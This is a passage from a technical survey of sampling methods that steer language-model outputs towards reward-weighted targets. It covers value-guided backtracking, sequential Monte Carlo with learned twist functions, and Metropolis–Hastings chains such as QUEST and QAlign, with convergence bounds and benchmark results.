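If the values are exact, the weights for appending add up to the weight for deleting, so VGB is equally likely to append or delete. Errors in the values upset this balance in a useful direction. In the second counterexample, VGB appends 0 and 1 equally often, but when it moves on from a partial text, it deletes the last token 65% of the time if that token is a 0 and 41% if it is a 1. In the first counterexample, the figures are 51.2% for the overvalued token *a* and 48.8% for *b*.

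The walk's long-run distribution can be derived from a tree that links each partial text to its one-token extensions. Let the link between a text y₁…yₜ and its shorter predecessor have weight p(y₁…yₜ) · V̂(y₁…yₜ), where p is the base probability and V̂ is the value estimate. VGB's weights at a text, multiplied by that text's base probability, equal the weights of its links. VGB therefore chooses links in proportion to their weights, and its long-run probability of being at any text is proportional to the total weight of that text's links.

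A complete text has only one link, with weight p(y) · V̂(y). If the sampler uses the true reward for complete texts, this weight is p(y) exp(r(y)/β), the unnormalised target probability. Complete texts therefore appear in exactly the right proportions, however wrong the estimates are for partial texts. Those errors affect only how much time the walk spends at partial texts and how long it takes to converge.

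### Guarantees and running time

Rohatgi and colleagues prove a bound on that time for estimates that are within a factor 1 + ε of the true value at every partial text. To bring the total variation distance below δ, VGB needs a number of steps proportional to

H² · (1 + ε)⁴ · log(1/δ),

apart from further logarithmic factors. The H² reflects the balance between appending and deleting, since a random walk without a preferred direction needs about H² steps to travel a distance H. In the second counterexample ε is 1, so this expression is 16 times as large as for exact values, but it doesn't grow exponentially with length.

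If the walk is at a partial text when the steps run out, the user has to start again. The walk ends at a complete text with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H), which is 1 in 880 for 100 tokens and 10% errors. Repeating it until it succeeds takes about H³ steps in total. Making the walk stay longer at complete texts reduces this to H², which the researchers suspect is close to the limit for algorithms of this type. Ordinary token-level sampling takes H steps.

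Regression rarely guarantees that every value is accurate. A second theorem therefore requires only that the ratio between estimated and true values, and its inverse, average at most 1 + ε over the beginnings of texts from the target distribution. The sampler also no longer needs to know the true reward. However, the number of steps now grows with H⁵, and the guarantee is much weaker. VGB produces each output with at least δ/(48H(1 + ε)²) times its target probability, except for a set of outputs with total target probability δ. For 100 tokens, 10% errors and δ = 0.1, an output outside this set could still be 58,000 times too rare. Token-level sampling can do far worse. In both counterexamples, it makes outputs that hold about half of the target's probability exponentially too rare as the length grows.

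Regression normally doesn't provide even this weaker condition. Training on the base model's outputs controls the average error over texts that the base model tends to write, which may hardly overlap with texts that are likely under the target. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case in which the average error under the base model is exponentially small, but no algorithm that relies on the estimates can sample well. The estimates are wrong only for beginnings that the base model almost never produces, but half of the target's probability lies on a single completion of one of these beginnings.

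### Tests on brackets, code and constrained text

In the experiments, VGB stops at the first complete text it reaches instead of running for a fixed number of steps. This saves time but gives up the guarantee, because the first complete text may not follow the target distribution unless the values are exact. The bias can still be small. In the first counterexample, treating the walk as an electrical network gives a total variation distance below 0.02 at any length. The walk tries each early letter many times before it finishes a text, so an error at one letter matters less the more letters follow it.

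The bracket task described earlier, which computer scientists call the Dyck grammar, gives the most detailed results. Rohatgi and colleagues trained a small language model on sequences in which 80% of the brackets were square, then had it complete an opening of 16 round brackets. It balanced the brackets only 2.8% of the time. They trained a value estimate on 10,000 of its completions and drew 3,000 outputs with each method, without using the true reward.

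| Method | Correct | Distinct correct outputs | Average steps per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Token-level sampling | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| Best of 8 candidates at each token | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| Best of 32 candidates at each token | 92.6% | 1 | 544 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |

Always choosing the candidate with the highest value estimate gives correct outputs but little variety, and with 32 candidates all the correct outputs are the same string. VGB is almost as accurate and keeps the variety of token-level sampling, but it takes 23 times as many steps as token-level sampling. The version with momentum switches less often between appending and deleting, which saves most of these steps.

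To test the distribution itself, the researchers used 12 openings and supplied the true reward for complete outputs. They compared the positions of opening brackets with those in exact samples. VGB had a smaller error than token-level sampling for all 12 openings, averaging 0.25 against 0.39. VGB with momentum did no better than token-level sampling, so it seems to trade accuracy for speed.

Plain rejection of whole outputs, which is exact, took an average of 604 steps over the 12 openings, and VGB took 416. Rejection was faster for two of the openings. At 17 tokens, then, VGB saves less than a third of the steps and is still biased. Its theoretical advantage depends on longer outputs, for which rejection quickly becomes infeasible, but then it is also hard to get exact samples to check VGB's distribution against.

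The evidence from Python code is weaker. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter language model, wrote test cases of up to 32 tokens. The error in the distribution of list lengths was 69.8 for VGB (standard error 8.0) and 92.2 for token-level sampling (standard error 6.6). The gap is a little more than twice its standard error. The two methods did about equally well on the share of strings in the lists, and 37.4% of VGB's lists were distinct, compared with 37.0% for token-level sampling.

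The benefit also depended on the value network's input. VGB produced valid test cases more often than token-level sampling when the value network used the base model's internal state averaged over all tokens written so far. This advantage disappeared when the network used only the state at the last token. The researchers suspect that the last state mostly reflects recent tokens and so reveals little about earlier mistakes.

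VGB can also improve locally constrained decoding without any training. For the stories without the letter "e", the researchers set the value of a permitted text of t tokens to α^(H−t), with α between 0.1 and 0.5, and the value of a forbidden text to zero. If m is the base model's total probability of permitted next tokens, a move from a partial text deletes a token with probability α/(α + m). At α = 0.5, this probability is 33% when every next token is permitted and 96% when m is only 2%. The walk therefore backs out of dead ends such as the misspelt hamburgers.

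Only 6 of 10,000 unguided 32-token outputs satisfied the rule. Across a broad range of α, GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's sentences more coherent than those of locally constrained decoding. A larger Qwen model also assigned them a higher average probability per token. Both results suggest that backtracking removes some of the distortion, though neither is a comparison with exact samples from the target.

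VGB revises a single text. Sequential Monte Carlo also uses value estimates, but it extends many partial texts at once and copies the promising ones. Metropolis–Hastings methods propose changes to complete texts and accept or reject each change.

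## Sequential Monte Carlo

Gordon, Salmond and Smith introduced sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) in 1993 as the particle filter, and engineers have since used it for tasks such as locating a robot from noisy measurements. It suits language models because they generate text one token at a time.

### The algorithm

The sampler needs a base model and a value estimate V̂ for every partial text. For complete texts, V̂ is the true exp(r/β). The sampler starts with N copies of the empty text, called particles, and repeats three steps:

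1. Extend: the base model draws one more token for each particle.
2. Weight: each particle gets the weight V̂(longer text)/V̂(shorter text), so a token that raises the estimated value gives a weight above 1.
3. Resample: the sampler draws N particles from the current set, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to the weights. A particle with a large weight usually gets several copies, and one with a small weight often gets none.

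After the last token, the sampler picks one particle with probability proportional to its weight and returns it. A step can also add a block of tokens or a whole sentence.

In the three-answer example at β = 1, the exact values are 1.35 for the empty text, 1 for "The" and 4.46 for "Actually". A particle that begins with "The" gets a weight of 0.74, and one that begins with "Actually" gets 3.31. If there are two particles, one with each opening, resampling fills each of the two places with "Actually" 82% of the time. SMC with two particles returns C in 2.6% of runs, compared with 1.9% for soft best-of-n with two draws and 14.9% under the target distribution. The gain over soft best-of-n is small because in 81% of runs neither particle begins with "Actually", so resampling has no such particle to copy.

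Copying also reduces variety. Even if 32 particles have equal weights, each has a 36% chance of leaving no copy at a resampling step, and after roughly 60 such steps all 32 usually descend from a single early particle. The final set is therefore much less informative than 32 independent draws. To limit this loss, many implementations resample only when the effective sample size of the weights falls below a threshold.

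### An unbiased estimate of Z and a biased draw

The weights also provide an estimate of the partition function:

Ẑ = V̂(empty text) · (mean weight at step 1) · … · (mean weight at the last step).

The expected value of Ẑ is exactly Z, however poor the value estimates are. With a single particle, every estimate for a partial text appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so the estimates cancel. The product reduces to exp(r/β) for the finished text, and the average of this over the base model's outputs is Z. With N particles, a particle of weight w gets on average w/(mean weight) copies, and Ẑ contains the mean weight as a factor. Multiplying the number of copies by this factor gives w, so resampling leaves the expected value unchanged.

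The same holds for each output separately, so weighting each run's output by that run's Ẑ would make the frequencies exactly right. As with importance sampling, the bias comes from ignoring that weight. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reject, Resample, Repeat* that the total variation distance from the target is at most half the average of |Ẑ − Z|/Z. With two particles in the example, this bound is 0.208 and the true distance is 0.178. In the 81% of runs without "Actually", the output is always A and Ẑ is 1, whereas Z is 1.35.

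Value estimates affect how much Ẑ varies between runs, but not its average. Better estimates make the weights more even, which reduces the bias for a given number of particles.

### Learned twist functions and better proposals

In the SMC literature, value estimates are called twist functions. In 2023, Lew and colleagues steered language models with SMC, using tests that look at most a few tokens ahead. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues trained a neural network to compute twist functions for rewards that depend on the complete text.

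Contrastive twist learning trains the value estimates by minimising the sum of KL(πₜ ‖ π̂ₜ) over all lengths t. Here πₜ is the distribution of the first t tokens of texts from the target, and π̂ₜ is proportional to the base probability of a partial text times its value estimate. Each update raises the value estimates for beginnings of target texts and lowers them for partial texts drawn from π̂ₜ, and the two effects balance when the distributions match. This direction of the KL divergence heavily penalises an estimate that is far too low for a beginning the target often produces. Such an error is serious in SMC, because the algorithm cannot recover a beginning once no copies of it survive.

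The method needs samples from the target, which the sampler itself is meant to produce. Zhao and colleagues draw complete texts with the current estimates and weight them by the true reward, so that the sampler and the estimates can improve together. A hard rule can stall this process. When the goal was a story that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic, there was no training signal until the first such story was sampled by chance. In a comparison on softer goals, most methods did better with exact target samples than with the same number of approximate ones, but exact samples took much longer to collect.

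Twist functions can also improve the first step of the algorithm. The sampler can draw the next token in proportion to base probability times value estimate, as in token-level guidance, instead of drawing it from the base model. The weight is then the average value estimate over all one-token extensions, divided by the estimate for the current text. It equals 1 everywhere if the estimates satisfy the averaging rule from the previous section, so uneven weights indicate that the estimates are inconsistent.

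The first counterexample in that section shows how the weights correct errors in the value estimate. The estimate is 10% too high after the letter *a*, so token-level guidance samples *a* 52.4% of the time and *b* 47.6%. At the next step, a particle ending in *a* gets a weight of 0.955 and one ending in *b* gets 1.05. Since 0.524 · 0.955 and 0.476 · 1.05 are both 0.5, resampling restores the 50/50 split, apart from the bias due to a finite N.

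This proposal requires a value for every token in the vocabulary, so Zhao and colleagues designed the network to output all the values at once. For the last token, the reward model would have to score every possible ending. They instead use a learned approximation and correct for it in the final weight.

On the stories rated above 99% toxic, importance sampling from the base model usually found no qualifying text, even in batches of up to 2,048 samples. SMC with base-model proposals and learned twists eventually reached close bounds on log Z, which implies nearly exact sampling. Using the improved proposal, both methods reached similarly close bounds with far fewer samples, and resampling made no visible difference. The stories were only ten tokens long, so errors had few steps over which to accumulate.

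### What the two KL divergences showed in 2024

Zhao and colleagues also compared samplers that generate a single text without resampling. Two were language models trained towards the target, one with proximal policy optimization (PPO) and one with distributional policy gradient. PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF at the time, minimises KL(q ‖ π), while distributional policy gradient minimises KL(π ‖ q). The remaining samplers used token-level guidance with learned twists.

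The tasks were to write 20-token toxic stories, write 10-token one-star reviews, and fill a 15-token gap before a given ending. Each cell gives KL(q ‖ π) followed by KL(π ‖ q), in nats.

| Method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Filling a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twists | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.9 / 8.9 |
| Twists learned by FUDGE | 3.24 / 2.00 | 1.01 / 0.77 | 60.9 / 19.9 |
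| Distributional policy gradient | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.3 / 4.9 |
| PPO | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.4 / 14.1 |

For toxic stories, PPO has the lowest KL(q ‖ π), the divergence it minimises, but in the other direction, KL(π ‖ q), it is worse than both contrastive twists and distributional policy gradient. This is the pattern to expect from mode dropping, where a model writes plausible toxic stories but rarely or never produces some kinds that the target contains.

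The gap-filling results fit the same explanation. PPO ranks second of six methods by KL(q ‖ π) and fourth by KL(π ‖ q), where its divergence is almost three times that of distributional policy gradient. In this task, however, several of the other methods trained on exact target samples, which PPO could not use. On the reviews, PPO does worse than contrastive twists by both divergences, and its results varied widely between training runs.

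The evidence for mode dropping is therefore indirect, because it comes from divergences and the experiment did not identify which kinds of story were missing. The models were also small, even for 2024. The reviews used GPT-2 Medium, and the other two tasks used a model that writes simple children's stories.

### How many particles are enough

Theory for SMC long required value estimates that are close to the truth for every partial text. Golowich and colleagues replaced this with an average condition in March 2026. For texts of H tokens, their theorem has two conditions:

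- the action-level coverage, as defined in the previous section, is at most C;
- the χ² divergence of πₜ from π̂ₜ is at most D for every length t.

SMC with N particles and base-model proposals then has a total variation distance from the target of at most

√(H² · C · (D + 1)/N).

The χ² divergence measures the error in the value estimates. One plus the divergence equals the average of V̂/V times the average of V/V̂, where both averages are over beginnings of target texts. Multiplying all estimates by the same constant does not change the divergence. Errors on texts that the target never produces matter only through their effect on the search.

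With perfect value estimates, D is 0. For 100 tokens and a coverage of 2, guaranteeing a distance of 0.1 requires 100² · 2/0.1² = 2 million particles, or 200 million tokens. In the same situation, rejection sampling one token at a time would need about 200 token draws to produce an exact sample.

The bound looks better when value estimates are wrong. In the second counterexample from the previous section, the value estimate always ignores the latest token, which makes token-level guidance almost entirely wrong after 100 tokens. For SMC, D is only 0.21, whatever the length. Each token affects the estimate one step late, but the particles that contain good tokens are still in the set and can be copied then. About 1.8 million particles guarantee a distance of 0.1.

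Rohatgi and colleagues analyzed VGB under essentially the same condition on value estimates, but could show only that it gives most outputs a reasonable share of their target probability. SMC has a stronger guarantee, a bound on total variation distance. It also needs only H rounds of parallel computation, while VGB must take its steps one after another.

A few badly undervalued beginnings can make D enormous. Golowich and colleagues prove a second bound for such cases. It excludes beginnings whose probability under π̂ₜ is more than M times too low and adds their target probability to the error. The bound holds for every M. If M is fixed, the added term does not shrink as N grows, but a larger N allows a larger M, which excludes fewer beginnings.

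### Why perfect values do not make SMC exact

The two million particles are enough, but nobody has shown that they are necessary. Golowich and colleagues give a simple case that can be solved exactly. The base model generates 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each 1 doubles the weight of the text, so each token is 1 with probability 2/3 under the target distribution. With perfect value estimates, SMC with N particles generates 1 with a probability about 0.15/N below 2/3.

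The shortfall arises because a particle's chance of being resampled depends on the other particles' weights. With two particles, resampling favours a 1 only if the other particle has a 0, since two 1s have equal weights. The probability of a 1 is therefore 58.3% instead of 66.7%. The error in the expected number of 1s grows in proportion to H, while the standard deviation of that number grows only with √H, so the number of particles has to grow at least with √H to keep the error from outgrowing the standard deviation.

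For 100 tokens, about 13 particles bring the distance below 0.1 in this case, but the theorem guarantees this only with 1.3 million. The guaranteed bound falls as 1/√N, while the error in this case falls as 1/N. It is an open question which rate describes the worst targets.

Golowich and colleagues remove the competition with a variant called SMC with rejection sampling. To fill each place in the new set, it picks a particle at random, extends it by one token and accepts the result with probability proportional to V̂(longer text)/V̂(shorter text), repeating until it accepts one. The distribution of an accepted token then depends only on the text before it. With one particle, the method is ordinary token-level rejection sampling, which is exact when the values are exact. In general, the distance is at most 1/√N times the sum, over all lengths, of the square root of the χ² divergence.

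The following table applies both bounds to texts of 100 tokens and gives the number of particles that guarantees a distance of 0.1.

| Value estimates | SMC | SMC with rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, with a coverage of 2 | 2,000,000 | 1 |
| 10% too high after the letter a | 1,500,000 | 2,200 |
| One token late | 1,800,000 | 210,000 |

Each accepted token takes more than one attempt on average, up to roughly the value of the coverage, so the savings in computation are slightly smaller than they appear in the table.

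Another variant applies rejection to whole runs. It returns a run's output with probability proportional to Ẑ and otherwise starts again, because weighting outputs by Ẑ would make their frequencies exact. The error falls exponentially as the number of particles grows, and the number needed grows with H instead of H². However, the value estimates must be within a constant factor of the truth for every partial text, and the user must know that factor to set the acceptance probability.

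### A limit for methods without lookahead

All these methods choose which particles to keep at length t without using value estimates for longer texts. Golowich and colleagues call such methods myopic and prove that, in the worst case, the number of particles they need grows with the length of the text. Even if the coverage is 2 and every value estimate is within a factor of about 20 of the true value, there are targets for which a myopic method with only log H/(4 log log H) particles almost never produces any output from some set that has at least half of the target's probability.

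The proof uses blocks of tokens nested inside one another. The estimate shows which choice for a token is right only at the end of a block, so until then the sampler must either pick one choice or keep particles with both. Keeping both leaves fewer particles for each, and the same problem recurs on a smaller scale for the tokens inside the block.

The bound grows extremely slowly. The formula gives 1.3 for a million tokens, and it applies only to sufficiently long texts. The bound's significance is theoretical, since a single particle is enough at any length when the estimates are perfect. It also gives a reason to look ahead, or to backtrack as VGB does.

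### Testing the theory by switching prompts

To test whether the two conditions matter in practice, Golowich and colleagues needed a target with known values. They used Qwen3-0.6B with one prompt as the base model and the same model with another prompt as the target. The exact value of a partial text is then its probability under the target divided by its probability under the base model, and sampling exactly from the target takes no more computation than ordinary generation.

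In one experiment, both prompts asked for the same short story, such as a scene in which a dragon negotiates peace with the last human kingdom, so sampling from the base model alone would have been exact. The value estimates were deliberately distorted to favour a different style, such as a news article, early in the text, and the distortion faded towards the end. Across 50 styles, with 32 particles and 64 tokens, the sampling error had a correlation of 0.81 with the KL divergence of πₜ from π̂ₜ halfway through the text.

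The other experiment used exact value estimates and varied the target prompt, again with 32 particles but with 32 tokens. The error was larger when the target was further from the base model per token. A third test varied the number of particles from 2 to 128. More particles reduced the error, and SMC did better than best-of-n and token-level guidance without resampling.

These results support the theory's account of what makes sampling harder, but they don't test the bound itself. The χ² divergences were much larger than the number of particles, so the theorem gave no guarantee, and the researchers had to use KL divergences in place of both quantities in the conditions. They measured error by comparing the average log-probabilities of outputs under the two prompts, and these averages can match even when the distributions are quite different.

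### Accuracy in mathematics and code

Most users of SMC want correct answers. According to Golowich and colleagues, Puri and colleagues reported in 2025 that particle filtering with a process reward model beats best-of-n on average on mathematics benchmarks. The method could still lower accuracy on some problems, so Golowich and colleagues ran both methods 100 times on each of the 500 competition problems in MATH500. They used a small Qwen2.5 model, with 32 particles for SMC and 32 independent draws for best-of-n, and each method returned the solution that the process reward model scored highest. SMC was at least as accurate as best-of-n on the vast majority of these problems. It was also more accurate on most problems from two years of the AIME, a harder competition.

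Calls to the process reward model were the main computational bottleneck, so the researchers resampled only after blocks of up to 64 or 128 tokens. They cut each block at its last punctuation mark or line break because the scores were often unreliable when a solution stopped mid-sentence or mid-formula.

In *Sampling for Quality*, Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026) estimate the value of a partial text without training a twist function. They let the model continue the text twice, weight the results by reward and average them. To save computation, they do this only for duplicated particles with low rewards. For each of these, the sampler proposes a new final block and uses the estimates to decide whether to accept it. The table gives the share of problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved at the first attempt on MATH500, HumanEval (programming) and GPQA (science).

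| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.8% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Best-of-n | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.2% |
| SMC without lookahead | 71.0% | 78.7% | 32.3% |
| SMC with lookahead | 79.0% | 87.8% | 38.4% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) on mathematics | 74.0% | 56.1% | 35.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two SMC rows, because both methods used 16 particles and the same rewards. The improvement comes from lookahead and revision together, and revision also uses extra computation. On HumanEval, unit tests provided the reward and also decide the final score, so the large lead over best-of-n and GRPO partly reflects better information. With another model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO was slightly ahead on MATH500, at 78.5% against 78.2%.

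These accuracy figures do not show that SMC samples accurately from its target. In the method of Markovic-Voronov and colleagues, resampling and revision target different distributions, so adding particles would not generally make the output follow either one.

Golowich and colleagues directly tested the connection between χ² divergence and accuracy on ten MATH500 problems. They made the process reward model's estimates sharper or flatter and recorded how often a randomly chosen final particle was correct. Their theory predicts worse results with a larger divergence, but accuracy was often higher when the divergence was larger. They suspect that sharp estimates eliminate wrong partial solutions more effectively but also eliminate some kinds of correct solution, and that losing those solutions makes the divergence very large.

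Ten problems and one small model are weak evidence, but the explanation is mathematically plausible. Suppose a problem has two kinds of correct solution, and the target produces each half the time. A sampler that writes only the first kind is always right, although its total variation distance from the target is 0.5 and KL(π ‖ q) is infinite. A sampler that is wrong 10% of the time and otherwise produces the two kinds equally often has a distance of 0.1. When the target contains only correct answers, accuracy is at least 1 minus the distance, so sampling close to the target ensures high accuracy but is not necessary for it.

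The first sampler would be a poor choice for finding rare undesirable behaviour before users do, because a sampler that finds only one kind of failure misses the others. Zhao and colleagues sampled toxic stories as an example of such a search. For tasks with a right answer, Golowich and colleagues suggest the weaker goal of covering some of the target's probability instead of matching the whole distribution.

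## Markov chain methods

Token-level guidance and sequential Monte Carlo need value estimates because they evaluate unfinished texts. Markov chain Monte Carlo can work without them. It starts from a complete text and repeatedly proposes a changed version, which the reward model can score directly. The result is a Markov chain, a random sequence in which each text depends only on the one before it. With a suitable rule for accepting changes, the chain visits each text, in the long run, in proportion to its probability under the target distribution. The token-deleting walk of Rohatgi and colleagues is also a Markov chain, but it moves between partial texts.

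### The acceptance rule

The standard rule is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which Metropolis and colleagues published in 1953 and Hastings generalised in 1970. Let q(y′ | y) be the probability of proposing y′ when the current text is y. The chain moves to y′ with probability

min{1, [π(y′) · q(y | y′)] / [π(y) · q(y′ | y)]}.

Otherwise it stays at y, which then counts once more. The partition function Z appears in both π(y′) and π(y), so it cancels.

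The rule works because it preserves π. If the chain is at each text y with probability π(y), moves from y to y′ occur with frequency π(y) · q(y′ | y) times the acceptance probability. This product equals the smaller of π(y) · q(y′ | y) and π(y′) · q(y | y′). Swapping y and y′ doesn't change it, so moves in the two directions balance and the probabilities stay at π.

The simplest proposal is a fresh draw from the base model. The base probabilities then cancel too, and the acceptance probability is min{1, exp((r(y′) − r(y))/β)}. In the three-answer example at β = 1, a chain at A always accepts a proposed move to C, while a chain at C accepts a proposed move to A 5% of the time. The next table compares the chain's last text with soft best-of-n for the same number of base-model draws, counting the chain's starting text as one draw.

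| Draws | Share of C, soft best-of-n | Share of C, chain | Total variation distance, soft best-of-n | Total variation distance, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9% | 1.9% | 0.186 | 0.171 |
| 16 | 8.2% | 10.0% | 0.067 | 0.049 |
| 100 | 13.3% | 14.9% | 0.016 | 0.0001 |

The chain's advantage extends beyond this example. Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid (2026) prove in *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* that, for every number of draws, the chain is at least as close to the target as soft best-of-n, in total variation and in both directions of the KL divergence. Neither method requires knowing the highest possible reward.

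Fresh proposals still require exponentially many draws for long texts. Kurennoy and colleagues show this for texts made of independent, identical parts, and the limit applies to any method that selects one of several independent draws. To do better, a chain has to reuse parts of its current text.

### Cutting and rewriting a text

Earlier chains for text usually changed one token at a time. Faria, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *QUEST*, tested such changes on a machine translation and found that they almost always lowered its score. A sentence with one replaced word is seldom a good sentence. They therefore proposed a larger change:

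1. Choose a position in the current text uniformly at random.
2. Keep the tokens before it and let the base model write a new ending.
3. Score the new text and accept or reject it.

In this example, about half of these proposals improved the translation. QUEST was built to sample sets of translations. Faria and Smith applied the same proposal to reward models trained on human preferences and called the method QAlign.

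QAlign's acceptance rule follows from the general one. Let |y| be the number of tokens in y, and suppose the cut is at position i. The chance of choosing this cut is 1/|y|, and the base model then writes the new ending with probability p(new ending | kept tokens). The reverse move, from y′ back to y, requires the same cut in y′, with probability 1/|y′|, and then the old ending. So

q(y | y′) / q(y′ | y) = (|y| / |y′|) · p(old ending | kept tokens) / p(new ending | kept tokens).

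Because the two texts share the kept tokens, their target probabilities have the ratio

π(y′) / π(y) = exp((r(y′) − r(y))/β) · p(new ending | kept tokens) / p(old ending | kept tokens).

When the two ratios are multiplied, the base probabilities cancel, and the acceptance probability is

min{1, exp((r(y′) − r(y))/β) · |y| / |y′|}.

Suppose the current text has 200 tokens and a reward of 2, the proposed text has 100 tokens and a reward of 1, and β = 1. The chain accepts the proposal with probability exp(−1) · 200/100, or about 0.74. The reward difference alone would give 0.37. The length ratio doubles this to correct for how often the chain proposes each move, not to favor short answers. A particular cut is half as likely in the longer text, so the chain attempts this move half as often as the reverse one.

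The rule requires only a base model that can continue a given beginning and a reward model that can score the result. Because the rule doesn't need token probabilities, QAlign can also use a model available only through an online service, if the service allows such continuations. If another model writes the endings, the probabilities no longer cancel, and the user has to compute them under both models.

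### The limit and the short chain

The chain converges to the target from any starting text because a cut at the first token can produce every text the base model can write. Convergence is guaranteed only in the limit of infinitely many steps, so after a finite number the distribution of the current text still depends on the starting text. The mixing time is the number of steps needed to bring the total variation distance from the target below a chosen threshold, whatever the starting text. It is unknown for language models with learned rewards.

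Practitioners often discard the first part of a chain, called the burn-in, to weaken the influence of the starting text. QUEST has a setting for this, but QAlign's voting formula averages over every text, including the first. A burn-in removes the bias from the starting text only if it is about as long as the mixing time, so discarding an arbitrary number of steps may not be enough.

The main difficulty is changing early tokens. To change the first sentence, the chain has to replace everything after it, and a new ending from the base model is usually worse than one that has been through many rounds of selection. The example of ten independent sentences in the section on rejection sampling shows the size of this effect. If each cut falls at the start of a random sentence, the average acceptance probabilities once the chain has reached the target distribution are as follows.

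| Part rewritten | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The last sentence | 76% | 20% |
| All ten sentences | 14% | 0.0002% |

At β = 1, the chain redraws the first sentence about once every 73 steps. At β = 0.5, it does so less than once every four million steps, so in practice the first sentence stays fixed once the rewards become high.

Faria and colleagues observed this pattern in real translations. The accepted cuts clustered near the end of the sentence, especially at lower β. Many accepted proposals were also exact repeats, because the base model often has only one likely way to finish a sentence. For longer passages, the chain's translations were worse than ordinary samples according to a separate quality metric. The researchers suspect that the metric used as the reward is the main cause, since it kept rising even for long passages.

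*Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (2026) shows theoretically that temperature has a similar effect on another kind of chain, which redraws one token at a time with a model trained to fill gaps. The mixing time for n tokens is at most of order n log n at high temperatures but can be exponential at low temperatures.

### Correlated texts and repeats

Successive texts share their beginnings, so a thousand texts from a chain contain less information than a thousand independent draws from the target. Even fresh proposals produce correlated texts, because each rejection repeats the current text. In the three-answer example at β = 1, a chain with fresh proposals that reaches C stays there for about 18 steps on average. A thousand steps contain 149 copies of C on average, but these come from eight or nine separate visits, so the share of C varies widely between chains.

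The list must still include the repeats. If it included a text only when the chain accepted a proposal, C would make up 1.3% of the list instead of 14.9%, because C's high reward mainly affects how often the chain rejects proposals to leave it. The published descriptions are unclear on this. QUEST's pseudocode adds a text only after an acceptance, and Faria and Smith describe QAlign's output as the set of accepted samples, although their voting formula counts every step.

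A chain generates about half as many tokens as the same number of independent draws, because a random cut leaves half the text in place on average. It still takes longer, because each step has to wait for the previous one. For 2,000 source texts with 128 samples each, QUEST took about six hours on one graphics processor, while independent sampling took one hour. Part of the difference came from scoring every proposal with a large quality metric.

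### Choosing β for the chain

Faria and Smith set β so that the chain accepted about half of its proposals on 128 training problems from GSM8K, a grade-school math dataset. This gave β = 1 for one reward model and β = 0.5 for another. They used these values on all their benchmarks.

β thus depends partly on what the chain can manage, so the researchers chose their target partly for ease of sampling. This is a reasonable engineering choice, but it means that the experiments do not test whether QAlign could sample from a more demanding target. The same β also produces different acceptance rates on prompts whose rewards are spread more or less widely.

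Faria and Smith argue that a high acceptance rate makes the chain mix well and keeps it from getting stuck. However, the rate is an average over all cuts, so a chain could accept half its proposals overall while accepting nearly every change to its last few words and almost none to its opening. Separate acceptance rates for early and late cuts, or several chains started from different texts, would be better evidence of mixing.

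### Results for QUEST and QAlign

Faria and colleagues tested QUEST on translation between English and both German and Russian, using two 7-billion-parameter language models. QUEST did better than ordinary sampling in six of eight settings when quality and diversity were plotted together. The main experiments used a target proportional to exp(r/β), without the base model. Including the base model in the target gave translations of similar quality but slightly less diversity.

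A small test of QUEST's sampling used a reward that depended only on the length of a summary. QUEST reproduced the target's distribution of rewards better than ordinary sampling or reweighting a batch did. But rewriting endings makes it easy to change length, so this kind of reward may be unusually easy for the chain.

For QAlign's first experiment, Faria and Smith trained a reward model on pairs of solutions selected by whether the final answer was correct. The base model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and each method generated 4,096 solutions per problem. On GSM8K, QAlign's error rate kept falling as the number of solutions grew. Best-of-n was ahead for a while but then became worse, for reasons covered in the discussion of wrong reward models. On GSM-Symbolic, which alters the numbers in such problems and adds irrelevant clauses, QAlign needed a large budget just to match a majority vote that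 ignored the reward model.

The second experiment used Tülu 3, an openly published family of models. The base model had been trained only on example answers, and the reward model on general preference data. The comparison included a version of the base model trained by direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the model directly to the preference data. Each method used 1,024 solutions per problem, and the table gives accuracy in percent.

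| Benchmark | Best-of-n | Majority vote | Weighted vote | QAlign | Majority vote with DPO model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 31.6 | 49.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 | 55.8 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 74.3 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| TruthfulQA (misleading questions) | 45.3 | 43.7 | 46.1 | 51.5 | 45.4 |
| MMLU-Redux (knowledge) | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 59.3 | 72.6 | 49.5 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
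| Average | 53.5 | 62.3 | 59.2 | 67.1 | 65.6 |

QAlign has the highest average, but voting over the DPO model is slightly better on three of the five benchmarks. Most of QAlign's lead comes from TruthfulQA. Without that benchmark, the averages would be 70.9 for QAlign and 70.7 for voting.

QAlign takes its final answer from a vote over the texts in the chain (by word overlap for IFEval), while best-of-n returns a single text, so the 13.6-point gap between them does not measure the value of better sampling. A majority vote over ordinary base-model outputs, with no reward, averages 62.3, so voting may account for much of the gap. QAlign's remaining 4.8-point lead over this vote is a better estimate of what the reward and the chain add together. Faria and Smith do not report accuracy for a single text from the chain, which is what a sampler would normally give a user.

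If the weighted vote uses the same β as QAlign, both approximate the same target and should agree given enough samples. On IFEval they differ by 25.9 points after 1,024 samples, so at least one must still be far from the target's answer. The weighted vote is more likely to be far off, because a few high rewards can dominate its weights, but the experiment does not establish that QAlign has converged.

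### Power sampling

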